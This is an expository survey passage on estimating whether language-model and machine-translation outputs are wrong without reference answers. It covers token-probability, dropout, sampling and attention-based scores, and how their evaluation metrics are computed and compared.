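# Detecting a Model's Own Errors from Its Internal States Without Reference Answers

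## Errors, references and the signals inside a model

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and modern translation systems, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, a model computes values that the reader doesn't see: a probability for each candidate token, a pattern of attention over the earlier text, and long lists of activations in its layers. Researchers use these values to estimate whether an output is wrong, producing an error score, a single number that should be higher for wrong outputs than for right ones.

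Such scores matter most where no reference exists. A reference is a known correct answer or a human translation that the output can be checked against. Outside of tests there usually isn't one, since a person who already had a good translation would have little reason to ask for another. With a usable error score, a program can still hold back its most doubtful outputs or send them to a human. Translation researchers use the term "quality estimation" for predicting how good an output is without a reference. Researchers who study general language models use the terms "hallucination detection" and "uncertainty quantification", and the two literatures share many methods.

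The idea is older than neural translation. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, borrowed confidence estimation from speech recognition and trained small neural networks to predict whether a suggestion of up to four words would match the reference translation. The translation model's own probability was the most informative single feature. A summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University in the same year concentrated on whole sentences, and Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) described its work in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, marked single words as correct or incorrect by comparing each word's probability with a threshold.

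### One answer, token by token

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model answers "It is Sydney." Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token of the question with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Each component reads the vector at its position and adds its result to it. The vector after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. This running total is called the hidden state, and there is one for each token position at each layer.

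When the model processes "is", each attention head divides a total attention weight of 1 among the tokens up to and including "is". These weights determine how much the head draws on each token. One head might put most of its weight on "Australia" and another on the first word of the question. Many translation systems have an encoder for the source sentence and a separate decoder that writes the translation, and some heads in these systems spread their weight over the source words. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, describe these weights as a soft alignment between source and target, but add that a transformer's many heads make the weights hard to interpret this way.

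The model computes token probabilities last. It multiplies the final layer's hidden state at the latest position by a large matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of "Sydney" therefore comes from the hidden state at the preceding word, "is". The hidden states at "Sydney" arise one step later, when the model processes that word as input, so anyone who reads hidden states has to choose a position as well as a layer.

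Even a small model computes many values for each token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, hidden-state vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. For each token the reader sees, the model therefore computes 131,072 hidden-state values, 1,024 attention patterns and 128,000 probabilities.

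To score a whole answer one has to combine its tokens. The probability of an output y of length T, given the input x, is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

Suppose the four tokens "It", "is", "Sydney" and the full stop have probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.90 (invented figures). Their product is 0.342, the sum of their natural logarithms is −1.07, and the average of those logarithms is −0.27. Both the sum and the average are called sequence log-probability. The sum falls with each added token, which makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long. With the average, a few high-probability tokens can hide a low-probability one.

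The example also shows why a low probability need not mean an error. The 0.80 for "It" reflects other ways to begin the sentence, such as "The capital is". *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) says a good score should usually ignore uncertainty about wording when the meaning stays the same. It is worse when a wrong answer gets a high probability. If "Sydney" had received 0.97, the token probabilities would have shown no sign of the error, and Fomicheva and colleagues note that softmax probabilities tend to be overconfident.

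Other signals require running the model more than once. In Monte Carlo dropout, the researcher runs the model several times with random units switched off and measures how much the output or its scores vary. To compute semantic entropy, the researcher samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Semantic entropy is zero if every answer names Sydney, even in different words, and high if half of them name Canberra instead.

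### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Writers use "unsupervised", "reference-free" and "black-box" for detectors that do without something, and the missing thing differs.

The first condition is that the detector has no reference answer when it scores a new output at test time. Every method covered here meets this condition. References are still needed to evaluate a detector, because judging how good it is requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

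A stricter condition is that the detector was also built without labelled errors. Label-free methods meet this condition. The average token log-probability, for example, needs no examples of right and wrong outputs, and Fomicheva and colleagues took their quality scores from the translation system alone. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict correctness from a model's internal signals, so it fails this condition because someone must first collect outputs and mark them as right or wrong. Once trained, it scores new outputs without any reference, so a probe can be both supervised and reference-free.

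Methods also differ in their access to the model. Black-box methods use only the text, while white-box methods (called glass-box in translation research) also read probabilities, attention weights or hidden states. Many people associate quality estimation with unsupervised scoring, but it can be supervised or unsupervised, with either kind of access. When Fomicheva and colleagues wrote in 2020, the best quality estimation systems were supervised models that learned from large sets of human-scored translations and used no information from inside the translation system.

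| Method | Labelled errors needed to build it | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | None | Token probabilities |
| Entropy of attention weights | None | Attention weights |
| Similarity among sampled answers | None | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | None | Sampled answers, often with their probabilities |
| Supervised quality estimation | Translations with human quality scores | Usually source and translation text |
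| Probe | Outputs marked right or wrong | Hidden states, attention weights or probabilities |

Some methods are hard to classify as label-free or not. Density-based methods model where the hidden states of training examples lie and treat an input far from them as suspect. They need data but, in their basic form, no labels of right and wrong. A detector built on a label-free score can still need labels to set its threshold. Ueffing and Ney tuned their thresholds on a separate development set, and anyone who wants to flag errors rather than rank outputs must do something similar. Converting a raw score into a percentage that users can take literally raises the same problem, since the calibration methods of Vashurin and colleagues all need a held-out set of outputs whose quality is known.

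Vashurin and colleagues observe that providers of closed models often expose only the generated text. An interface that does return probabilities may return only some of them. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, from a vocabulary of many thousands. For models of the GPT-5 series, a poster in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* says the expected reply is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", logprobs being the logarithms of token probabilities. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them after turning reasoning off. Google's interface rejected a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash with a similar message, according to *Get logprobs at output token level*. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy and date quickly, but none of these requests returns hidden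 states or attention weights. Methods that depend on those signals are therefore limited to people who run an open model themselves or work at the company that runs the closed one.

### Errors, lies and unsupported statements

An error is a mismatch between an output and the facts, or between an output and its source. A lie also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and to intend to mislead. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital because "Sydney" often appears near "Australia" in its training text has made an error but has not lied. An error detector should still flag the answer. It may well miss a deliberate falsehood, which may not come with the usual signs of doubt. Lie detection is covered in a separate literature.

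The word "hallucination" covers two different failures. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, and content can be one without being the other. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. If it names Charles Dickens, it contradicts the source. If it names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, it makes a claim that is not in the source but may be true. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in the document is supported but false. In translation, the term has a narrower meaning, an output detached from the source sentence. Few translation researchers would call one wrong number a hallucination, though it is an error.

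This affects what a detector's results mean. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) scores multiple-choice and arithmetic answers by accuracy, and translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. It scores summaries with AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the input document supports the summary. The 1797 sentence could count as an error in the summarisation test and as a correct answer in a trivia quiz. The two tests measure different abilities, so doing well on one is weak evidence that a detector will do well on the other.

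### How to tell whether an error score works

Human raters grade translations on a scale, for instance from 1 to 100, so quality estimation studies usually report a Pearson correlation. For scores sᵢ and quality ratings qᵢ with means s̄ and q̄ it is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²]

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. An error score should correlate negatively with quality, but authors often flip the sign so that higher is better. A few extreme outputs can change r a lot, and r does not measure how much better the remaining outputs are after the doubtful ones are removed.

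Where outputs are simply right or wrong, most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random wrong output gets a higher error score than a random right one, and for a small set one can find it by counting. Take six outputs, two of them wrong:

| Output | Error score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
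| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.3 | right |
| F | 0.1 | right |

Two wrong and four right outputs make eight pairs. A scores higher than all four right outputs, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. C scores higher than D, E and F but lower than B, which gives three more, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the score tends to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones.

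Average precision is calculated from the same ranking. For each wrong output, one takes the share of outputs from the top of the ranking down to that point that are wrong. This share is 1 out of 1 at A and 2 out of 3 at C, which gives an average of 0.83. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common errors are. If each right output in the table were replaced by ten with the same score, AUROC would remain 0.875, but average precision would drop to 0.58 because ten right outputs would now rank between A and C. Guessing on a large set gives an average precision about equal to the share of wrong outputs, so whether 0.4 is excellent or worthless depends on that share.

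Both measures need a verdict of right or wrong. When quality comes in degrees, researchers have to choose a cut-off first, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that the choice has been quite arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. They prefer the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. One discards outputs in order of their error scores, the most doubtful first, and records the average quality of what remains after each step. The area under this curve is A_score. A perfect ordering, which discards the worst outputs first, gives A_oracle, and a random order gives A_random. Then

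PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A PRR of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means a random one, and a negative value means that the detector discards good outputs before bad ones. In the example, a right output has quality 1 and a wrong one 0. Discarding A raises average quality from 0.67 to 0.80, discarding the harmless B lowers it to 0.75, and discarding C raises it to 1.00. The average over the six points of the curve (from no output discarded to five) is 0.869, compared with 0.911 for the perfect order and 0.667 for a random one, which gives a PRR of 0.83.

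That figure depends on how PRR is computed, which varies between papers. The study of uncertainty-aware attention heads uses only the first half of the curve, because few users would discard more than half of their outputs. This gives 0.69 for the six outputs. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% for one dataset and 30% for another, to match the share of hallucinations in each. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, replace the doubtful outputs with correct ones from a human instead of discarding them. Their version gives 0.75 for the same six scores, and for right-or-wrong outputs it equals 2 × AUROC − 1 (here, 2 × 0.875 − 1). A PRR of 0.5 in one paper and 0.4 in another may therefore differ only because the papers stop the curve at different points.

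## Quality scores taken from a translation system

In 2020, the human-scored translations used to train supervised quality estimators existed for only a few languages and subjects, so Fomicheva and colleagues tried to estimate quality from the translation system itself. They assumed that the more confident a system is, the better its translation, and they derived nine label-free measures of that confidence from token probabilities and attention weights. To test the measures, they needed many human ratings of translations from systems whose internal values they could read, and no existing dataset offered both.

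### The translations and their ratings

The team therefore built its own dataset. It took sentences of 50 to 150 characters from Wikipedia and trained transformers for six language pairs with very different amounts of training data. To ensure enough bad translations for German and Chinese, it chose the sentences that shared the fewest words with the training data.

Professional translators then rated 10,000 translations per language pair from 0 to 100. A rating of up to 10 meant an incorrect translation, 51 to 69 an understandable one with typos or grammatical errors, and 90 or more a perfect one. Three people rated each translation. If their ratings were more than 30 points apart, another rater's score replaced the most divergent one. A second group gave each development and test sentence three more ratings. The team standardised each rater's scores to adjust for differences in strictness,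 then averaged the scores for each translation. For each language pair, the team set aside 7,000 translations to train supervised estimators for comparison and published results on a test set of 1,000.

| Language pair | Sentence pairs in training data | Mean rating | Range of the middle half of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 23.7 million | 84.8 | 80.7–92.7 |
| English–Chinese | 22.6 million | 67.0 | 58.7–79.0 |
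| Romanian–English | 3.9 million | 68.8 | 50.1–92.3 |
| Estonian–English | 880,000 | 64.4 | 40.5–89.3 |
| Sinhala–English | 647,000 | 51.4 | 26.0–77.7 |
| Nepali–English | 564,000 | 37.7 | 23.3–49.0 |

### Scores from a single run

The simplest score is the average token log-probability, which for the "It is Sydney." example was −0.27. For a translation y of T tokens and a source sentence x it is

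TP = (1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

This uses only the tokens that the system actually wrote. Output entropy also takes in the alternatives at each step. If Pₜ(v) is the probability of vocabulary item v at step t, then

Softmax-Ent = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ Pₜ(v) log Pₜ(v)

Entropy is low when a few words have nearly all the probability, and the team expected the chosen word to be right in that case. When the probabilities are nearly equal, the system could almost as well have picked any other word.

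Both scores are averages, and an average hides how confidence varies within the sentence. Take two translations of two tokens each, with token probabilities [0.25, 1.0] and [0.5, 0.5]. The natural logarithms are −1.39 and 0 for one, and −0.69 twice for the other, so both have a mean log-probability of −0.69. (The paper's own illustration pairs [0.1, 0.9] with [0.5, 0.5]. Those have equal mean probabilities, but their mean log-probabilities are −1.20 and −0.69.) The standard deviation of the log-probabilities, L, tells the two translations apart, at 0.69 and 0:

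Sent-Std = √(E[L²] − E[L]²)

Here E[ ] stands for the average over the tokens. Among its Estonian sentences, the team found two translations with similar mean log-probabilities, −0.50 and −0.48, but raters gave the first 62 points and the second 1. In the second translation, function words had very high probabilities and content words had low ones, so the spread was wider.

### Scores from repeated runs with dropout

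Monte Carlo dropout, proposed by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani in 2016, switches off random units in a network at test time. This was already done during training to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Each run uses a slightly different network, and together the runs approximate a range of models that fit the training data about equally well. The training data supports a translation if its probability stays high in every run. A sharp drop when a few units are missing means that the original confidence depended partly on chance features of one set of weights.

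Fomicheva and colleagues ran each system 30 times, switching off 30% of units as they had in training. More than ten runs brought very little improvement on the development data. They scored the same translation in every run and took the mean and the variance of the results:

D-TP = (1/N) × Σₙ TPₙ

D-Var = E[TP²] − E[TP]²

where TPₙ is the mean log-probability in run n, N is the number of runs, and E[ ] is now the average over runs. A further score, D-Combo, is 1 − D-TP/D-Var. Because D-TP is negative, low confidence raises this score while high variance lowers it, although both are supposed to be signs of a bad translation.

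The other use of dropout is to let the system write a new translation in each run and compare the results. Lexical similarity is the average similarity over all pairs of translations hᵢ and hⱼ:

D-Lex-Sim = (1/C) × Σ_{i<j} sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)

C is the number of pairs, and sim is Meteor, an automatic measure of how well the words of two sentences match. One Estonian sentence in the test data says that people fish for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. The system translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout on, its other translations mentioned a silver bullet, a carpenter and "the chicken's gavel and the coffin". For a sentence it translated well, the variants differed only in details such as "split" or "gap". Lexical similarity takes more computation than D-TP because the system must generate N new translations instead of rescoring one.

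### Attention entropy

If attention weights work as a rough alignment, a target word that draws on one or two source words should be a safer translation than one that draws a little on all of them. For a target of I tokens and a source of J tokens, with αⱼᵢ the weight that target token i puts on source token j,

Att-Ent = −(1/I) × Σᵢ Σⱼ αⱼᵢ log αⱼᵢ

A target token that puts all its attention weight on one source token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its weight evenly over ten has an entropy of 2.3. Each head in each decoder layer gives a separate value. The team had no way of knowing which heads matter, so they used either the lowest value or the average over all heads.

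### Correlations with human ratings

The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings, with signs flipped where needed so that higher is better. The two supervised estimators in the last rows learned from the 7,000 rated translations per language pair. PredEst (Predictor-Estimator) first learns to predict missing words from translated text. BERT-BiRNN builds on BERT, a pretrained language model.

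| Score | Si–En | Ne–En | Et–En | Ro–En | En–De | En–Zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability (TP) | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Output entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Spread of log-probabilities | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
| Dropout mean (D-TP) | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Dropout variance (D-Var) | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
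| D-Combo | 0.286 | 0.418 | 0.475 | 0.383 | 0.189 | 0.225 |
| Dropout lexical similarity | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
| Attention entropy, lowest | 0.097 | 0.265 | 0.329 | 0.524 | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| Attention entropy, average | 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| Attention entropy, best head | 0.255 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 0.636 | 0.241 | 0.168 |
| PredEst (supervised) | 0.374 | 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.685 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
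| BERT-BiRNN (supervised) | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

Averaging over dropout runs improved on the plain log-probability for every pair, by 0.156 for Estonian but only about 0.05 for Romanian and German. Variance alone did much worse because it doesn't reflect how probable the translation was. The better of D-TP and lexical similarity beat PredEst on all six pairs and BERT-BiRNN on three, though only barely for Estonian. Correlations were lower for Nepali and Sinhala than for Estonian and Romanian, and the drop was larger for the supervised systems than for the dropout scores. The team attributes this to systems like PredEst needing large amounts of translated text to learn from. These were strong results for scores that need no ratings, but PredEst and BERT-BiRNN were the openly available estimators at the time, and better ones appeared within the year.

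Every method, including the supervised ones, correlates weakly with human ratings on English–German. Three quarters of the German translations were rated above 80, so there was little variation in quality to predict. Two raters of the same German translation differed by 13.7 points on average, which is more than the 12-point range covered by the middle half of translations. Averaging several raters removes some of this noise, but much of the remaining variation is still disagreement among raters. Romanian translations ranged from terrible to perfect, and the system's quality scores correlated best with human ratings there. The difference between the correlations of 0.26 for German and 0.69 for Romanian therefore reflects the two test sets as much as the quality score.

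Attention entropy was the weakest signal. Languages don't match word for word, so a good translation can draw on many source words. Attention heads also serve different functions, and averaging mixes useful heads with irrelevant ones. The best single head did far better, with a correlation with human ratings of 0.636 for Romanian, close to that of the plain log-probability. But finding that head requires computing this correlation for every head, so this version needs labels. Attention has since proved more useful for catching translations that are detached from the source sentence.

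### Unfamiliar text and different translation systems

A confidence score is most useful on text unlike the training data, where errors are more likely. To test scores on such text, Fomicheva and colleagues compared held-out Estonian sentences of the same kind as the training data with the 500 Estonian Wikipedia sentences furthest from that data, as measured by the encoder's hidden states. Plain mean log-probability barely changed, from −0.440 on the held-out sentences to −0.445 on the Wikipedia sentences, while the dropout mean fell from −0.592 to −0.685. In terms of typical token probability, these are drops from 0.644 to 0.641 without dropout and from 0.55 to 0.50 with it.

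Only the second drop was statistically significant, and a good confidence score should drop this way. But the experiment was small and compared only average confidence. It did not measure whether the scores still ranked good translations above bad ones on the unfamiliar sentences. A score could fall by the same amount for every sentence and be no better at finding errors.

The team also varied the translation system, again for Estonian, and had people rate 400 translations from each version. The ratings below are averages on the 0–100 scale.

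| Version | Correlation of score with ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.482 | 58.88 |
| Same, with dropout mean as score | 0.526 | 58.88 |
| Four transformers averaged (ensemble) | 0.538 | 61.19 |
| Words drawn at random by probability | 0.533 | 42.02 |
| Older recurrent network | 0.502 | 43.63 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.449 | 51.20 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.424 | 55.12 |

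Systems that translate better do not always give more useful quality scores. Random sampling produced much worse translations than the standard method, but its probabilities tracked their quality a little better. These differences in correlation are small for samples of this size, since a correlation of 0.50 on 400 sentences has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.57. The ensemble produced the best translations and the most useful scores, which fits the idea behind dropout, since both methods average over several networks.

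During 60 passes through the training data, translation quality levelled off, while the correlation between probability and quality declined. The team thought the correlation likely fell because a model that already gets most training examples right can still reduce its training loss by raising its probabilities further. Two systems that translate equally well can therefore differ in how well their probabilities predict translation quality.

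### From standalone scores to features

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions in quality estimation, and in 2020 its organisers released this dataset along with the translation systems. In *BERGAMOT-LATTE Submissions for the WMT20 Quality Estimation Shared Task* (2020), Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues entered their scores in two ways. The dropout mean, used directly, had an average correlation of 0.49 over the six language pairs. A regression model trained on all the scores, including the attention entropy of every head, reached 0.60, and the correlation for German rose from 0.26 to 0.46. The regression model could learn from human ratings which heads were useful, and for German the attention entropies did better than the probability or dropout scores.

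The same team also submitted estimators that used only the source and the translation. One built on XLM-R, a large pretrained multilingual model, averaged 0.69. The regression model was still appealing because it was much smaller, with at most 199 input features compared with the XLM-R estimator's 564 million parameters. However, the standalone scores were no longer competitive with the best supervised systems.

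A translation system's internal values can improve an estimator that already reads the text well. Moura, Vera and colleagues (2020), in *IST-Unbabel Participation in the WMT20 Quality Estimation Shared Task*, added seven of the 2020 scores to an XLM-R estimator. The scores helped most where the text-based estimator was weakest. On the validation data, the correlation rose from 0.479 to 0.526 for German and from 0.526 to 0.546 for Chinese, while five other pairs gained between 0.005 and 0.020.

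Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, found larger gains with a wider set of features. On the test sets, German rose from 0.377 to 0.509, and the other pairs gained between 0.017 and 0.064. Part of the gain came from features outside the translation system, which measured how similar a sentence was to the training data or used a separate language model to fill in masked words of the source. Adding features could also make the estimator worse, as on the German development set, where its correlation was 0.442 with no features and 0.173 with 22.

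Wang and colleagues found that the scores with the highest correlations were often not the most useful additions to the estimator. For Sinhala, the dropout mean was the best predictor on its own, but adding a feature from the masked-word model improved the estimator most. They explain that XLM-R already captures part of what the dropout scores measure. For instance, a difficult source sentence tends to lower a translation system's confidence, but a model that reads the source well can detect that difficulty too. A high standalone correlation is therefore poor evidence that a score adds information beyond the text.

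Researchers then began to apply the same methods to the estimator. In *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Zerva, Van Stigt and colleagues (2021) combined scores from the translation system with two other sources of uncertainty: disagreement among human raters and their estimator's uncertainty about its own predictions. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) reports that running an estimator repeatedly with dropout, which measures uncertainty about the rating rather than the translation, helps predict how far off its quality scores are. However, the repeated runs take a lot of computation, and dropout makes the quality scores themselves less accurate.

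Supervised estimators have also started to use the hidden states of large language models. In *ALOPE*, Sindhujan, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave such models a source sentence and its translation and trained a small regression layer on the hidden states of different layers. Middle layers often worked better than the last, with rank correlations of up to about 0.75 for Estonian and 0.68 for Nepali. However, these hidden states come from a model that reads a finished translation, so they do not necessarily reflect the uncertainty of the system that produced it.

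### Large translators without dropout

Many translations now come from large language models, for which the strongest of the 2020 scores is hard to compute because it relies on dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that developers usually leave dropout out of large models because training goes through the data only once, which gives the models little opportunity to overfit. When they trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, the versions without it did better on their language tests. It is still possible to switch off units in such a model at test time, but the model never learned to work with units missing, so a drop in probability might reflect the damage more than uncertainty about the translation. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for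 Machine Translation*, computed dropout scores for two older types of translation model but not for Aya 23, a large language model whose layers have no dropout.

Repeated sampling is the usual replacement for dropout. The network stays the same, and the system draws each token at random according to its probability. The two methods measure different things. Samples can differ because a sentence has many good translations, even if the model has no doubt about its meaning. Variation under dropout comes from changes to the network, although an ambiguous sentence can increase it too.

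Lexical similarity is easy to reuse because it needs only a set of translations. In their 2024 benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues tested it on French–English and German–English translation by large language models, using COMET to measure quality. Its PRRs were 0.37 and 0.47 when samples were compared with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared sequence of words, and 0.30 and 0.36 with BLEU, which counts shared short phrases. The summed log-probability of a single translation scored 0.34 and 0.50, so the extra samples gave little or no improvement.

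Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, credit lexical similarity to the 2020 paper but replace word overlap with a model that judges how close two sentences are in meaning. They measure how much the chosen translation differs on average from the other samples, and multiply this by a score based on its probability. Their PRRs for the same two language pairs, averaged, were:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
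|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.376 | 0.252 | 0.381 |
| Length-averaged probability score | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.589 |
| Length-averaged score × difference from other samples | 0.617 | 0.745 | 0.648 |

Combining probability with sampling helped with all three models, so sampling adds some information that probability lacks. The choice between a sum and an average mattered more. The average did better in the 2025 results, but the sum did better on both language pairs in the 2024 benchmark, so neither is a safe default. Part of the difference may be that the translation tested in 2025 was the most probable of several samples.

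A token can also lose probability to other good wordings, as "It" did in the Sydney example. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, give the example of the German "Ich werde anfangen", which can be translated as "I will begin" or "I will start". "Begin" and "start" share the probability, so each looks doubtful although both are right. For Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, the product of token probabilities had correlations of only 0.145 to 0.183 with an automatic quality measure across nine language pairs. An entropy score from ten samples had a lower correlation of 0.093.

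Those figures are not directly comparable with the ones from 2020, because a raw product, like a summed log-probability, penalises long translations. Dinh and Niehues improved the result without any quality ratings by adding a second output layer that gives each token its own probability between 0 and 1, so that "begin" and "start" can both score high. They trained it on text the model had already learned from, and avoided treating likely alternatives as wrong answers. For English–German the correlation reached 0.468, compared with 0.148 for the ordinary probabilities and 0.562 for COMET Kiwi, a supervised estimator. The last hidden state evidently contained much of the information about quality, but the softmax had obscured it.

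A large language model can also state how confident it is, which older translation systems could not do. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) found in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* that these statements identify wrong words about as well as token probabilities and entropy do. The stated and internal scores hardly correlate, so each may catch errors the other misses.

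## Token probabilities and repeated sampling in general language models

A source sentence largely determines what its translation should say and roughly how long it should be, but a question leaves more open. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". All three answers are right, but they differ in length and probability.

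How length relates to quality also depends on the task. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that automatic ratings of translations hardly changed with length, longer solutions to school maths problems were wrong more often, and longer summaries of news articles were slightly better supported by the article. A score that depends on length can therefore look good on one task and bad on another.

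### Summing or averaging

Suppose a model answers "Sydney." in one run and "The capital city of Australia is Sydney." in another. In both answers, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.50 and every other token has a probability of 0.98 (invented figures).

| Answer | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Average log-probability | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney. | 2 | −0.71 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
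| The capital city of Australia is Sydney. | 8 | −0.83 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The last column is the exponential of the average, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses as a length-normalised probability. The short answer looks safer by the sum but the long one looks much safer by the average, although the model was equally unsure of the city both times. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the negative average, which ranks answers in the same order as the average.

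Vashurin and colleagues measured how uncertainty scores change with output length in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On German–English translation, the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities rose steeply with length (a slope of 0.445 on normalised scales), while perplexity, which is based on their average, fell slightly (−0.076). Averaging therefore overcorrects for length, but the remaining bias is much smaller.

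To correct this, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the output's length, and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For translation, this needs no labels. For maths and summaries, where length is related to quality, they fit a second line that predicts quality from length and add that trend back in. Fitting the second line requires outputs of known quality, so this version needs labels.

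With COMET as the measure of translation quality, the correction raised the PRR by 0.09 for the summed log-probability and by 0.05 for perplexity. It did not help lexical similarity among samples, which hardly depends on length. On the maths problems, the correction raised the PRR by 0.09 for perplexity but did not help the summed log-probability, probably because the sum already gives lower scores to long solutions, which are wrong more often. *TokUR* (2025) similarly found that, on three sets of maths problems, dividing the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC, and that length alone was a competitive error score. A good result for the summed log-probability on maths may therefore reflect the length of the solutions more than the model's uncertainty.

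Answer length can also distort which answers are labelled right or wrong. Many studies label them with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" contains all of it (a recall of 1), but only one of the answer's seven words matches (a precision of 1/7). F1, the usual combination of the two, is 0.25, so a common cut-off of 0.5 labels this right answer wrong. The summed log-probability also makes long answers look doubtful, so the evaluation credits it with detecting an error that the answer doesn't contain.

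In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that random mistakes in the correctness verdicts only add noise to the AUROC and at worst pull it towards 0.5, whereas mistakes that correlate with an error score favour some scores over others. They compared eight scores on four question-answering datasets, using seven ways of judging correctness. Answer length alone was a competitive error score when correctness was measured by word overlap, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. Language-model judges agreed best with human judgements on a set of 450 answers. Older rankings that rely on word overlap are therefore doubtful, especially where the summed log-probability ranks well.

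### Right answers that look doubtful

When two wordings such as "begin" and "start" are both good, they divide the probability between them. If k tokens are all correct at some position, the least probable of them can have a probability of at most 1/k. Dinh and Niehues (2025) studied this effect in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* and proposed a correction that uses only the probabilities the model has already computed.

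In the paper's main example, the speech model Whisper translated a spoken Vietnamese sentence about elephants and giraffes into English. Whisper gave "elephants" a high probability. For the giraffes, it gave every candidate a low probability and wrote "raccoons". After "Some animals", it divided most of the probability among a comma, "like" and "such as". The chosen token had a low probability in the last two cases, but only "raccoons" was an error.

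To check that ambiguity was the cause, they compared translation with transcription, where usually only one word is right. Whisper's chosen tokens mostly had probabilities close to 1 when it transcribed, but their probabilities varied much more when it translated. Two annotators looked at the leading candidates in 50 samples and judged 89% of the translation candidates valid.

The correction looks for a small group of leading tokens followed by a steep drop. It sorts the probabilities at each step from highest to lowest, p₍₁₎ ≥ p₍₂₎ ≥ …, and counts a drop after rank i as significant if

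p₍ᵢ₎ − p₍ᵢ₊₁₎ > max(0.3 × p₍ᵢ₎, 0.005)

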